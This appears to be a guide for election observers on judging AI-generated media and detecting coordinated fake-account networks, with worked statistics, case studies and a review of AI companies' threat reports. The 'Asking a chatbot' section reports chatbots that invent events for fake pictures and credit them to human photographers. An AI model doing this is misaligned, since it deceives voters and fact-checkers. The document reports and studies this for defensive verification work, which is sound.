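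Detectors also tend to do worse in languages with little or no training data, though the size of the drop varies between systems. The top five systems in the competition averaged 86.8% in languages with at least 1,000 clips in the training and development data and 81.7% in languages with fewer than 100. The winner's gap was under two points. In *SpeechFake* (2025), detectors trained on English and Chinese did noticeably worse in languages absent from their training data, including French and Hindi, but a model with earlier multilingual training did better.

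Results for video are also mixed across languages. Four detectors trained on English videos for *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) lost about 3% to 19% of their performance on Chinese and 10% to 13% on Spanish. *BabelFake* (2026) compared English, German, Italian, French and Spanish and found no language consistently harder than the others. Its best detector had an AUC between 77.5% and 83.8%. Observers cannot assume that a detector's advertised accuracy applies to their country, but before the campaign they can test the detector on local clips they know to be genuine or fake.

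### Why most flagged items can be genuine

Even a fairly accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If a mission collects 10,000 items, 2% of them synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of both the synthetic and the genuine items, it will flag 180 synthetic items and 980 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 180 | 20 | 200 |
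| Genuine | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 1,160 items, but only 180 of them, or about 16%, are synthetic. A mission that reported 1,160 AI-generated posts would overstate the true number almost sixfold and wrongly accuse the people behind 980 genuine posts.

The detector is still useful as a screen. It reduces the number of items to examine by almost nine-tenths while keeping 180 of the 200 fakes. Examining the remaining items at ten minutes each would take one person nearly five weeks, so analysts should begin with posts that have reached many people or could stop someone from voting.

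A second detector would help less than one might expect. Even if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, both detectors would flag 162 synthetic and 98 genuine items, so 62% of the items flagged twice would be synthetic. In practice, detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues found that a majority vote among their top three speech systems scored slightly lower than the best one alone.

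Real products have the same problem. Lin and colleagues found that Reality Defender had the highest accuracy on images, at 93.5%. Its published error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 4 of 32 genuine images. At those rates, only about 13% of its flags in the 10,000-item example would be correct. Thirty-two images are too few for a precise estimate, and the database deliberately includes genuine images that people had accused of being fake, which may be harder to judge. But the test doesn't justify treating a flag from a leading product as proof.

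A detector's flag is stronger evidence when observers already have a reason to suspect the recording than when they are screening thousands of clips. If half of the recordings that candidates dispute are fake, 90% of the same detector's flags on those recordings will be correct. The other 10% would be wrong, which is too many for an accusation that rests on the detector alone.

### Provenance data and watermarks

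Provenance data is information attached to a file that records who made it, with what tool, and how it was changed. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or AI tool that follows the standard writes a record into the file and adds a cryptographic signature. If anybody later changes the content or the record without updating the signature, the signature no longer matches the file.

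A valid record from an AI generator is strong evidence that the generator produced the file. A valid record from a camera shows that the camera took the picture, although the photographer may have staged the scene or pointed the camera at a screen. A missing record proves almost nothing, because many devices don't create one and it usually disappears when somebody takes a screenshot or a platform processes an upload. Lin and colleagues warn that labels based on such records could lead people to trust misleading content that has no label.

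A watermark is part of the image or sound itself, so it can survive changes that would remove an attached record. Google's SynthID adds a pattern that people cannot perceive but a matching detector can find. The fact-checker Schenk (2026) explains in *Warning* that a detected watermark is a very strong sign that somebody used AI to create or edit the file, but its absence may only mean that they used a different tool. When Schenk wrote, Google's Gemini chatbot could recognise only content from Google's tools, so people needed a separate OpenAI detector to check a ChatGPT image.

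A watermark may mean that someone used an AI tool to edit a genuine photograph, not to generate a fake one. A dishonest politician could deliberately retouch a damaging photograph this way, then cite the watermark as proof of fabrication. Observers who find a watermark still need to look for an earlier copy without it.

Tools for reading watermarks also make mistakes. In July 2026 Schenk's organisation, Lead Stories, found that Gemini repeated its answer about the first file in a chat when users uploaded a second one. Depending on the order of the files, it reported watermarks in genuine files or missed them in watermarked ones. Google fixed the fault that month. Observers can guard against such errors by checking each file in a new session and testing the tool on files of known origin.

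New laws should make these marks more common. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires large providers to offer a free public detector and to put what a California Assembly analysis calls machine-detectable "latent disclosures" in their output. The EU's AI Act introduced related duties on the same day and gives all providers in the EU until 2 December to make their content detectable.

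Early compliance with the California law was poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* (2026). Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the detectors that did exist, only one recognised all the images from its own company's generator. The law does not require one company's detector to read another's marks, so an observer may have to upload the same picture to several websites. People who run an openly available model on their own computer can often leave out the watermark.

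Visible marks are even less dependable. Free websites remove the moving logo that OpenAI puts on videos from its Sora generator. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) describes a repeat test of six image generators in October 2026. Only one company had made real safety improvements, and Gemini had stopped adding the visible watermark it put on images in the spring.

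Platform labels usually depend on these marks or on a declaration by the person who posts the file. AI Forensics found in June 2025 that TikTok and Instagram labelled AI content inadequately, so observers cannot treat an unlabelled post as genuine. A label can also be wrong or too broad. In 2024 Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had only retouched.

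### Asking a chatbot

Voters may ask a general-purpose chatbot whether a picture is real, and poorly funded observer groups may be tempted to do the same. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study of this approach that the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, ran from February to August 2026. The researchers used AI tools to make false election material, including a picture of someone stuffing a drop box with ballots and a fake government memo about ineligible voters, then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves.

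In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, said that chatbots sometimes made up an event for a fake picture, presented it as real, and credited the picture to a human photographer. When the researchers tested again after the California law took effect, Norden said, only Gemini had improved, because it now read the information attached to the file. Its answers also included a note that this information might not settle the question. In October, *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reported that most chatbots were still not checking for the required labels.

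In a smaller test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chatbots were much worse at identifying AI-made videos without a visible watermark. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 Sora videos of false claims and removed the watermarks with a free tool. They asked three chatbots two questions about each video, "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-made in 95% of its answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%, counting refusals as failures. With the watermarks on, the failure rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero.

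Chatbots also do badly with genuine pictures. *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots ten real news photographs and asked for the place, date and source of each. According to RNZ (2025), all seven failed to identify the photographs' provenance correctly. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false information about fake content even after the charity had published a correction.

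These chatbots change quickly, and a newer version may do better. But a group should not cite a chatbot's answer as evidence that something is real or fake until the group has tested that version on files already known to be one or the other. If a chatbot reports a watermark, the observer can check for it with the generator company's own detector.

### Source, context and witnesses

The oldest way to check a recording is to find out where it came from. An investigator looks for the earliest copy, searches for older pictures or footage that someone may have altered to make it, and compares the scene with maps, weather records and the candidate's schedule. They also contact the person who posted it, the people it shows, and anyone who should have been present.

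The strongest evidence that a recording or image is synthetic is a confession from the person who made it. In November 2025, a photograph of a Philippine lawmaker in a corruption scandal drew more than a million views. RNZ reported that the news agency AFP traced it to a web developer, who admitted making it "for fun" with Google's image generator. The admission established both how the picture was made and who made it. Finding the genuine footage behind an altered clip is almost as good, because anyone can compare the two.

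Proof that an event never took place shows that a clip of it is false, but not that AI was used, since an impersonator or an ordinary video editor could have made it. If the investigator finds neither an original nor a witness, the question remains open. The strongest evidence that a recording is genuine is usually an independent recording of the same event. Even a genuine recording may mislead if the person who posts it gives it a false date or cuts out the end of a sentence, and tests for AI generation will normally miss this.

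Three well-known election cases depended heavily on investigation of this kind.

The fake video of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal appeared in the last days before the vote on 24 October 2025. It imitated a news bulletin from Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ, with synthetic versions of its journalists. Connolly disowned the video within hours, and Meta removed it from Facebook. The claim was easy to disprove because the candidate was still campaigning and RTÉ knew what it had broadcast. An observer could have confirmed the facts by calling the campaign and RTÉ, without knowing which software had produced the video.

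In November 2025, Balázs Orbán, the political director of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, shared a clip on Facebook in which the opposition leader Péter Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar quickly called it an AI fabrication and announced a criminal complaint. His denial alone carries less weight here, because any politician might want to disown an unpopular plan. An observer would also ask where and when Magyar was supposed to have spoken, whether anyone had the full speech, and what his party's programme promised. Balázs Orbán shared the clip openly, but that doesn't establish who made it.

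The Slovak case of September 2023 was harder. Two days before the parliamentary election, an audio recording spread in which the liberal party leader Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss buying votes. Both immediately said it was fake, and AFP fact-checkers reported signs of AI manipulation. But because the conversation was supposedly private, there was no public schedule to check and no audience to question. The recording also appeared during the silence period required by law before the vote, when Slovak media had less freedom to report on the campaign, so many voters may not have heard the denials in time.

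In all these cases, the person shown was among the first to expose the recording. That person usually knows the truth first, but also has the strongest reason to lie about a real recording.

### The liar's dividend and inconclusive evidence

The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated. As voters learn how convincing deepfakes can be, politicians can more easily claim that a real recording of them is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump wrote that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at a rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there and news organisations had filmed the crowd from several positions, so the claim was readily disproved. A similar claim about a recording made in a private room would be much harder to disprove.

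Experiments provide some evidence that such denials work. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno presented more than 15,000 American adults with reports of political scandals, some followed by a politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim increased support for the politician when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video became widely available, so video may now offer less protection against false denials.

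Observers can help politicians dismiss real recordings as fake. If a mission wrongly calls a real recording fake, the politician can cite an impartial organisation to deny it. Repeated general warnings that "anything could be a deepfake" may also make such denials easier, even if the mission never mentions a particular recording. It is better to describe specific cases and how observers checked them.

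A mission does not always have to decide whether AI was involved. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* calls the accusation false and the video "likely AI-generated". An observer could likewise state firmly that a claim is untrue while leaving some doubt about how the recording was made.

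The wording of a finding should match the strength of the evidence. If the maker has confessed, or if the file carries a valid record from an AI generator and nobody has found an earlier version, the observer can say that AI produced it. If a detector flags the recording, the person shown denies it and nobody can produce an original, "probably synthetic" is fair if the report lists those reasons. When the evidence conflicts, the report might read: "The candidate denies making these remarks. We could not obtain the original recording and have not established whether it is authentic."

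If the mission cannot determine whether a recording is synthetic, it can still report how widely the recording spread, whether contestants kept sharing it after a credible correction, and whether the platform applied its own rules. It can leave the question open in its preliminary statement and return to it in the final report. It should not describe a recording as authentic merely because a detector failed to flag it.

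### Keeping evidence that others can check

An unresolved case may become clear months later, when a better detector appears or a court orders a company to release its records. By then the original post may have disappeared. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, sets a standard for collecting online material that a court may later examine. Most observers will never go to court, but they face the same questions about whether a file is complete and who has handled it.

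| Part of the record | What the observer should keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The earliest copy available, unopened in any editing program, plus a separate copy for tests | Re-saving can remove provenance data and traces of generation |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the file, calculated at collection | It reveals any later change |
| Address | The full web address, the account name and the platform's account number | Users can change a display name |
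| Time | When the post appeared and when the observer collected it, with the time zone | It shows whether the post came before a denial or a vote |
| Context | The whole page, with its source code, caption, comments, labels and view count | The same clip can be a joke on one page and a deception on another |
| Tests | The tool, version, date, settings and full result | Vendors change their tools, and some have faults |
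| Chain of custody | Who collected, copied, stored or opened the file, and when | It allows outsiders to rule out tampering |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different string, so two people with matching hashes can be confident that they hold identical files. A hash cannot show that a recording was genuine when the observer found it. It also cannot match a picture with a compressed copy, even if the two look the same.

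Screenshots record what a voter saw, including the caption and any label, but a screenshot of a video contains neither its sound nor its provenance data. Observers therefore also need the downloaded file. If a witness offers a recording, the observer should ask for a direct copy from the device, because many messaging apps compress files and remove their metadata. The witness may be at risk if the metadata includes a name or location, so before accepting the file, the mission needs to arrange secure storage and decide who can open it.

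Readers of an observer's own record must also trust the observer to be honest about when the post was online. If the observer saves the public page to an independent web archive at the same time, doubtful readers can check a second copy dated by the archive.

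## Finding networks of fake accounts and who runs them

Establishing that a video is synthetic does not show whether one person or a thousand linked accounts posted it. Analysts look for linked accounts by studying how accounts behave together, because people acting independently seldom share the same things at the same moments week after week. This can show that accounts are connected, but investigators usually need records held only by companies, courts or insiders to learn who controls them.

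### How coordination analysis works

The usual method has five steps:

1. Record who posted what, and when.
2. For each pair of accounts, count how often both shared the same item, such as a link or picture, within a short period.
3. Turn each count into a weight that allows for how much the two accounts post.
4. Discard the weak links and keep the groups in which most accounts have strong links to one another.
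5. Inspect those accounts by hand.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, calculate the weight as

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matches and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by the two accounts.

Suppose an analyst follows six accounts for a week and counts a match whenever two of them share the same link within two minutes. A, B and C post 20 times each, D posts 180 times, E 80 times and F 45 times. Six accounts make 15 pairs, and nine of those pairs have no matches. The other six look like this:

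| Pair | Posts by each account | Matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20 and 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 20 and 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| A and C | 20 and 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| D and E | 180 and 80 | 18 | 0.15 |
| C and F | 20 and 45 | 3 | 0.10 |
| A and D | 20 and 180 | 3 | 0.05 |

If the analyst keeps links of 0.3 or more, only A, B and C remain, each linked to the other two. D and E have more matches than any other pair, but their link is weaker because they are busy news outlets and 18 matches are a small part of what they publish. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis first tried raw counts, large genuine channels ranked above the fake ones, because outlets covering the same events post similar things. The analyst has to judge where to set the cut-off, and at 0.12 would wrongly report D and E as a second network.

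The analyst then opens the profiles. If A, B and C all joined on the same day under invented names, that is good evidence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. If they are three branches of a party that post from a shared schedule, they are coordinated but not inauthentic. The weights would be the same in both cases, so a mission should never publish the output of step 4 as a finding.

The method also needs a fairly complete set of posts with exact times, which platforms increasingly withhold from outsiders.

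### What language models hide

Copied text used to be one of the easiest signs of a network to find. Now an operator can have a language model reword a message for every account, so a search for identical posts finds nothing. Searches for stolen profile photographs also fail when the faces are generated. Operators can avoid mechanical timing more easily too, since software can give each account its own daily routine.

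Analysts can loosen their rules to compensate, but this produces more false alarms. If the operator of A, B and C spreads the posts over several hours, the analyst can widen the window from two minutes to six hours and find the matches again. But D and E might then have 60 matches instead of 18, which would raise their weight to 0.50, as high as that of the original link between A and C.

Some traces remain because an operator still needs accounts, websites and money, whoever or whatever writes the posts.

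| Signal | Who can usually see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many accounts created within a few days | Anyone, where the platform shows the date | People often join a platform before an election |
| Websites that share a server, registration details or advertising code | Outside investigators | Unrelated sites may use the same hosting company |
| Accounts that log in from the same device or address | The platform only | Colleagues may share an office |
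| Payments for websites, staff or AI subscriptions | Banks, vendors and courts, or the public after a leak | A contractor may have many clients |
| A sudden change of topic or activity | Anyone with the account's history | A football fan may take an interest in politics |

Each signal is fairly weak alone. For example, operators can get past a check of creation dates by buying old accounts, though the subject of those accounts' posts may then change abruptly. An observer who finds several of these signals in the same group of accounts has a much stronger case.

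### How well detectors find AI-written campaigns

Researchers seldom know for certain which real accounts belong to an operation. Many rely on lists of accounts that platforms have removed, which include only the accounts the platforms caught. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by adding their own fake campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran in 2025. A typical fake campaign had ten channels, each with ten ordinary posts a day as cover and four that pushed an invented claim. A language model wrote the posts.

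Each older detector worked only when the operators were careless in a particular way. A search for identical text found copied messages perfectly, but its AUC was between 36% and 53% once each channel reworded them, where 50% is no better than guessing. A search for simultaneous posting had an AUC of at least 95% when the channels posted within five minutes of each other and at most 54% when they spread their posts over six hours. A search for shared links worked only if the campaign used links.

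A detector that compares the meaning of posts did much better. It converts each post into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. It found every campaign that published four posts per channel a day, including those that mixed Russian and English, but it did much worse when each channel made only one vague campaign post a day. The ten channels it ranked as most suspicious then included one campaign channel on average if the channels just reworded the claim, and usually none if each wrote in its own style. An analyst would have had to flag about 32 genuine channels (16.6% of them) to catch eight of the ten campaign channels in the harder case.

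Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran the campaigns in a simulation where AI agents wrote the genuine channels' posts too. Every detector failed because the simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than the real ones, which made the whole platform look like one campaign. Real platforms are far less uniform, but the researchers warn that genuine posts may become harder to distinguish from a network's as more people write with AI.

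Another approach is to track how each account's behavior changes over time. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols for actions such as posting, replying and pausing. They cut the string into sessions and measured how much each session differed from the one before. Genuine users changed moderately. Some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically, perhaps because somebody had repurposed them. Accounts from the same campaign tended to change in similar ways.

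One study tested its detection method on 1,140 bots from a network that used ChatGPT to write its posts, and on 1,140 genuine accounts. The method scored 94% on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of fakes caught. Two older methods, one based on shared reposts and the other on posting times, each scored 99%. The bots still reposted the same material and posted at noticeably different times from people, so AI-written text alone is not enough to hide a network this careless.

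The results reversed on 32 older influence campaigns, which used a wider range of tactics. The new method averaged 88%, compared with 76% for posting times, 56% for hashtags and 53% for shared reposts. Its score on individual campaigns ranged from 71% to 100%.

Observers should not expect 88% in the field. Half of the accounts in each test were fake, and the program had already seen labelled examples from the same campaign. Fake accounts are much rarer in a real election, so most flags could be false alarms, as with deepfake detectors. Because the program needs labelled examples, it suits an observer who already has some confirmed accounts, perhaps from a fact-checker, and wants to find the rest. The data also predate Twitter's change to X, and both the operators and the platform have changed since.

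### Activists who look like a network

Real people often behave in ways that a coordination detector will flag. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that viral trends, memes and hashtags can lead many people to post alike out of shared emotion or identity, without any plan. Fast forwarding doesn't prove automation either. In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data, channels passed on half of all forwarded messages within about two hours and a tenth within about two minutes.

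These errors can fall mainly on one political side. In the hardest test, the meaning-based detector wrongly flagged 30% of genuine channels in a group that the researchers call "alternative geopolitics" and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compares wording made very different mistakes during the June 2025 war, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%). With so few channels, the exact percentages mean little. But an election mission that published a list with such uneven errors would seem to accuse one camp, even if its software was neutral. Before relying on a detector, observers should check its false alarms separately for each party's supporters.

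Successful propaganda makes the problem worse. When genuine channels in the simulation repeated a campaign's claim in their own words, the detector tended to flag them too. In each of two runs, it wrongly flagged 64 to 66 genuine channels, 11 of which had repeated the claim. In an election, such channels would belong to voters who believed what they read, and a mission should not describe them as part of the operation.

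Even when activists really are organised, it can be hard to choose a label for their activity. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), members of the youth wing of the German party AfD ran a Telegram channel to coordinate TikTok material during the 2024 European Parliament elections. They shared advice on avoiding suspension and offered money and other rewards for posting. The participants were real people expressing their own opinions, but viewers would not have known about the rewards.

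Observers have an advantage over a university researcher with a dataset because they meet parties throughout the campaign. They can ask whether a group of accounts belongs to volunteers, whether anyone pays them, and who can confirm it. A denial would not settle the matter, but if a party readily introduces the volunteers, the mission could avoid the serious mistake of reporting real people as a fake network.

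### Impersonation accounts on TikTok

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin-based group that monitors elections online, found many suspicious TikTok accounts without using sophisticated software. It looked for "murky accounts", which falsely present themselves as the official accounts of politicians, parties or governments without saying they are fan or parody pages.

DRI's researchers judged each account by visible signs. The profile picture often matched the real politician's or party's. Usernames had odd punctuation or added numbers, and several consisted of "afd.deutschland" followed by a number. Some accounts had unusual ratios of followers to accounts followed, or posted the same material repeatedly. DRI then reported the accounts to TikTok through a rapid response system for elections.

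In 2025, DRI identified 138 such accounts before Germany's federal election, 145 around Poland's presidential election and 323 before Romania's repeat presidential election, held after the 2024 vote was annulled. In Germany, 95 of the 138 imitated or supported the AfD, compared with 19 for the Christian Democrats and 18 for the Greens. In Romania, the accounts most often imitated Călin Georgescu, who was barred from standing. DRI suggests that the accounts may have used Georgescu's popularity to promote George Simion. The accounts imitating Simion got the most engagement.

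TikTok removed most of the accounts that Democracy Reporting International (DRI) reported, but the exact share for 2025 is uncertain. In a September 2025 filing under the EU's code on disinformation, DRI (2025) said that it had reported 606 accounts in the three countries and that TikTok had removed 414, or 68%. A March 2026 filing (DRI, 2026) gives 482 accounts and 394 removals, or 82%, even though its figures for the three countries still add up to 606. DRI's overall figure, which also covers the 2024 European elections, is 735 accounts with 78.9% removed. A dated public list of account numbers, with the outcome of each report, would let others resolve these discrepancies.

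TikTok removes accounts that it thinks broke its rules, for example on impersonation or violent content, so a removal does not show that accounts worked together. DRI did not set out to prove coordination. It considers the accounts' similar designs and mass support for one candidate suggestive of coordination but says this "cannot be confirmed definitively". Enthusiastic supporters could have copied one another, and some account owners may have wanted an audience they could later sell to.

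Election missions could easily adopt this method. They already compile a list of candidates' official accounts, so an assistant can search each platform for the same names and examine any accounts not on the list. The assistant should search equally hard for every contestant, because otherwise a high count for one party may only reflect a more thorough search. The method would miss the 5,000 invented citizens in the earlier example, because they impersonated nobody.

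### From the accounts to the operator

Once analysts have found a network, they can try to identify who runs it by examining technical records, such as server logs and file metadata, or by comparing its behavior with that of earlier operations. DRI concludes that no existing method is definitive and that analysts often settle for evidence that is "good enough". Domestic groups may also repeat foreign material because they agree with it, so not everyone who shares a message from Moscow is a Russian agent.

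Attribution also has several levels. Investigators may know which country the operators worked from but not which company employed them, or they may know the company but not its client. A mission that reads "the accounts originated in Russia" should not report that "the Russian government ran the accounts".

Outsiders can sometimes investigate a campaign through its websites. The pro-Russian campaign Doppelgänger copied real newspapers' sites and put the copies at similar web addresses. An observer can compare the address with the newspaper's real one, save the page and look up the domain's registration date. This proves that the site is an imitation, and shared registration details may connect it to others, but operators can use a registration service to hide their names.

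Observers also need to be careful with tips. The Operation Overload campaign sent fabricated reports of election interference to journalists and research groups, apparently to waste their time and to get its fakes wider attention when the recipients debunked them. An anonymous file claiming to expose a network, sent a few days before the vote, could have the same purpose.

### OpenAI's report of October 2026

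AI companies hold evidence that earlier investigators rarely had, because operators type their plans into the companies' products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two operations whose accounts the company had banned.

The first, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", worked from Russia and targeted Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some activity seemed aimed at domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators controlled a front called the Social Research Center, which called itself a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

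The second operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, mostly on the conflict between the United States and Iran.

OpenAI combined its own records with a search of the public internet. Observers could have done only the search.

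| Subject | What OpenAI's records showed | What an observer could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Prompts in Russian and Persian, and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location | No comparable evidence |
| The research centre | Control through an invented person, "Mia Clark", and progress reports to an unknown superior | The website, its more than 60 articles and the local staff |
| School events in Peru | The operators' claim to have emailed schools in the name of Lima's education authority | The email from a school, a check with the authority, and press coverage in Peru and Poland |
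| Forged documents | Requests to ChatGPT to produce them | Copies in circulation, fact-checks and official denials |
| The seven journalists | The same operators behind all seven | The articles, and the lack of any sign that the authors existed |
| Social media comments | Batches of comments written by ChatGPT | The comments, and how few people responded |

An observer in Lima could therefore have obtained the email from a school that received it and asked the education authority whether it had sent it. If it had not, the observer would have proved an impersonation, and perhaps a deliberate attempt to stage an event, but would not have traced it to Russia.

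Tests for synthetic text would not have helped much with the research centre, because its staff wrote much of the material themselves and in good faith. The deception was about who directed and paid for the work. OpenAI said that both operations closely resembled complex operations from before generative AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

Even with its own logs, OpenAI could not determine whether Politology, a Russian influence network with roots in the organisation of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran an operation that the company had disrupted. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) explains why the company suspected a connection. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to it, including a false story about Argentina's president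 buying Cartier collars for his dogs. But OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for things they had not done, so their claims are weak evidence that they belonged to the network.

Payments might provide a better link. In July 2026, according to Lautman, the research group INPACT found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the name of a man who coordinated Politology's work in the Central African Republic. The invoices are good evidence that somebody in Politology paid for AI tools, but nobody has connected those subscriptions to Dark Clark.

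OpenAI's *Sponsored Discontent* describes a likely Chinese operation that placed articles in Latin American news outlets. One article was publicly labelled "sponsored", so an observer who noticed the label could have asked the outlet who had paid. OpenAI also had non-public evidence of payment, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organisation.

### Threat reports as evidence

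Platforms and AI companies publish threat reports on operations they have found, removed and chosen to disclose. These reports are often the only evidence of where an operation came from, but they have several weaknesses.

Companies report what they find on their own services. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That count excludes operations run entirely with models on private computers, which leave no records with OpenAI. OpenAI may also see only part of an operation that it catches. The Russian operators in its *Operation “Stop News* (2025) had also used other companies' tools to make videos, and they had evidently continued after OpenAI exposed and banned the same operation a year earlier.

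The companies also have interests in what they report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese-origin campaign against the construction of US data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* includes an operation that spread false claims about ChatGPT users' data. The company acknowledged that it was the target and rated the operation's reach at the lowest level. These interests do not make the findings wrong, but readers should know about them.

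Relying on a company to expose operations close to its own interests would be unwise. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site that published 94 articles through an automated system and used invented reporters to request interviews. One recipient found the questions odd and passed the email to an AI safety nonprofit, which investigated without company logs. An AI detector classified 69% of the articles as entirely machine-written. Detectors can be wrong, so that figure is uncertain, but the fake bylines are a separate finding that is easier to check.

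Outsiders usually cannot repeat a company's analysis, because they have neither the prompts nor the account records. OpenAI's October report did not name the outlets that published the Iranian operation's articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) identified some of them: Daily Kos, where an invented author had posted in a section open to anyone, and Middle East Monitor, where NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the authors. These checks support the claim that the articles existed and that the authors were suspicious, but the attribution to Iran still depends on OpenAI's word.

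Investigators also tend to publish late. The earliest article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the company published its findings. An election mission could have arrived, observed and issued its final report in that time. Investigators have good reasons to wait, such as needing to watch an operation long enough to understand it, but a mission cannot count on hearing from them before the vote.

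The operators' claims of success are another source of error. OpenAI warns that these "cannot be taken at face value" because the operators were trying to impress their superiors. OpenAI rates operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far they spread but not whether they affected votes. It gave Dark Clark a 5, the highest rating it has given so far. NPR attributes this rating to a public response from a political figure, a Polish member of the European Parliament who reacted to the story from Peru. The Iranian articles got a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2.

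Reports are more convincing when another organisation can check part of them. In August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that involved the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds that the institute listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it. Any observer could have checked this by phoning the experts.

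Meta's threat reports are a useful comparison because a social network sees the accounts that post the content, while an AI company sees what operators ask for. According to DRI, Meta removed more than 900 accounts, profiles, groups and pages from Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025. It linked some to Chinese campaigns and some to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that Microsoft and OpenAI had already described in August 2024. Three companies with different data reached the same conclusion, which is stronger evidence than one company's word, but they were not fully independent. OpenAI published eight days after Microsoft, and later investigators often start from what earlier ones found.

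A mission can cite a company's threat report as it would cite any well-placed source with its own interests. It should name the company, keep the company's level of certainty, and state which parts the mission's own staff confirmed.

### Wording and shared formats

Companies already vary their wording to show how confident they are, though readers can't always interpret it. OpenAI wrote that the Iranian activity "appeared consistent with" a commercial contractor, but said it could not identify the contractor. "Consistent with" means only that the evidence does not rule out that explanation, but readers may easily take it to mean "probably".

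Intelligence agencies try to prevent this by attaching numbers to words. Under a US directive of 2015, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and analysts state separately how much confidence they have in their evidence. Observers rarely have enough data to justify a percentage, but they can define a few terms and use them consistently. For example:

| Evidence | Wording a mission could defend |
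|---|---|
| Accounts repeatedly share the same items at the same times | "The accounts appear to have acted together. We have not established whether they did so openly." |
| The accounts also use invented identities and joined within days of one another | "The accounts were very probably part of an inauthentic network. We do not know who ran it." |
| A company says its records point to a country, and nobody else has checked | "OpenAI reports that the operation originated in Russia. We could not verify this." |
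| Company records agree with independent evidence, such as authenticated invoices | "The contractor named in the invoices probably ran the network." |
| The operator admits it and documents support the admission | "The contractor ran the network." |

Only the last two name an operator, and neither names the operator's client. Observers would need further evidence to identify the client, such as a contract or payments to the operator.

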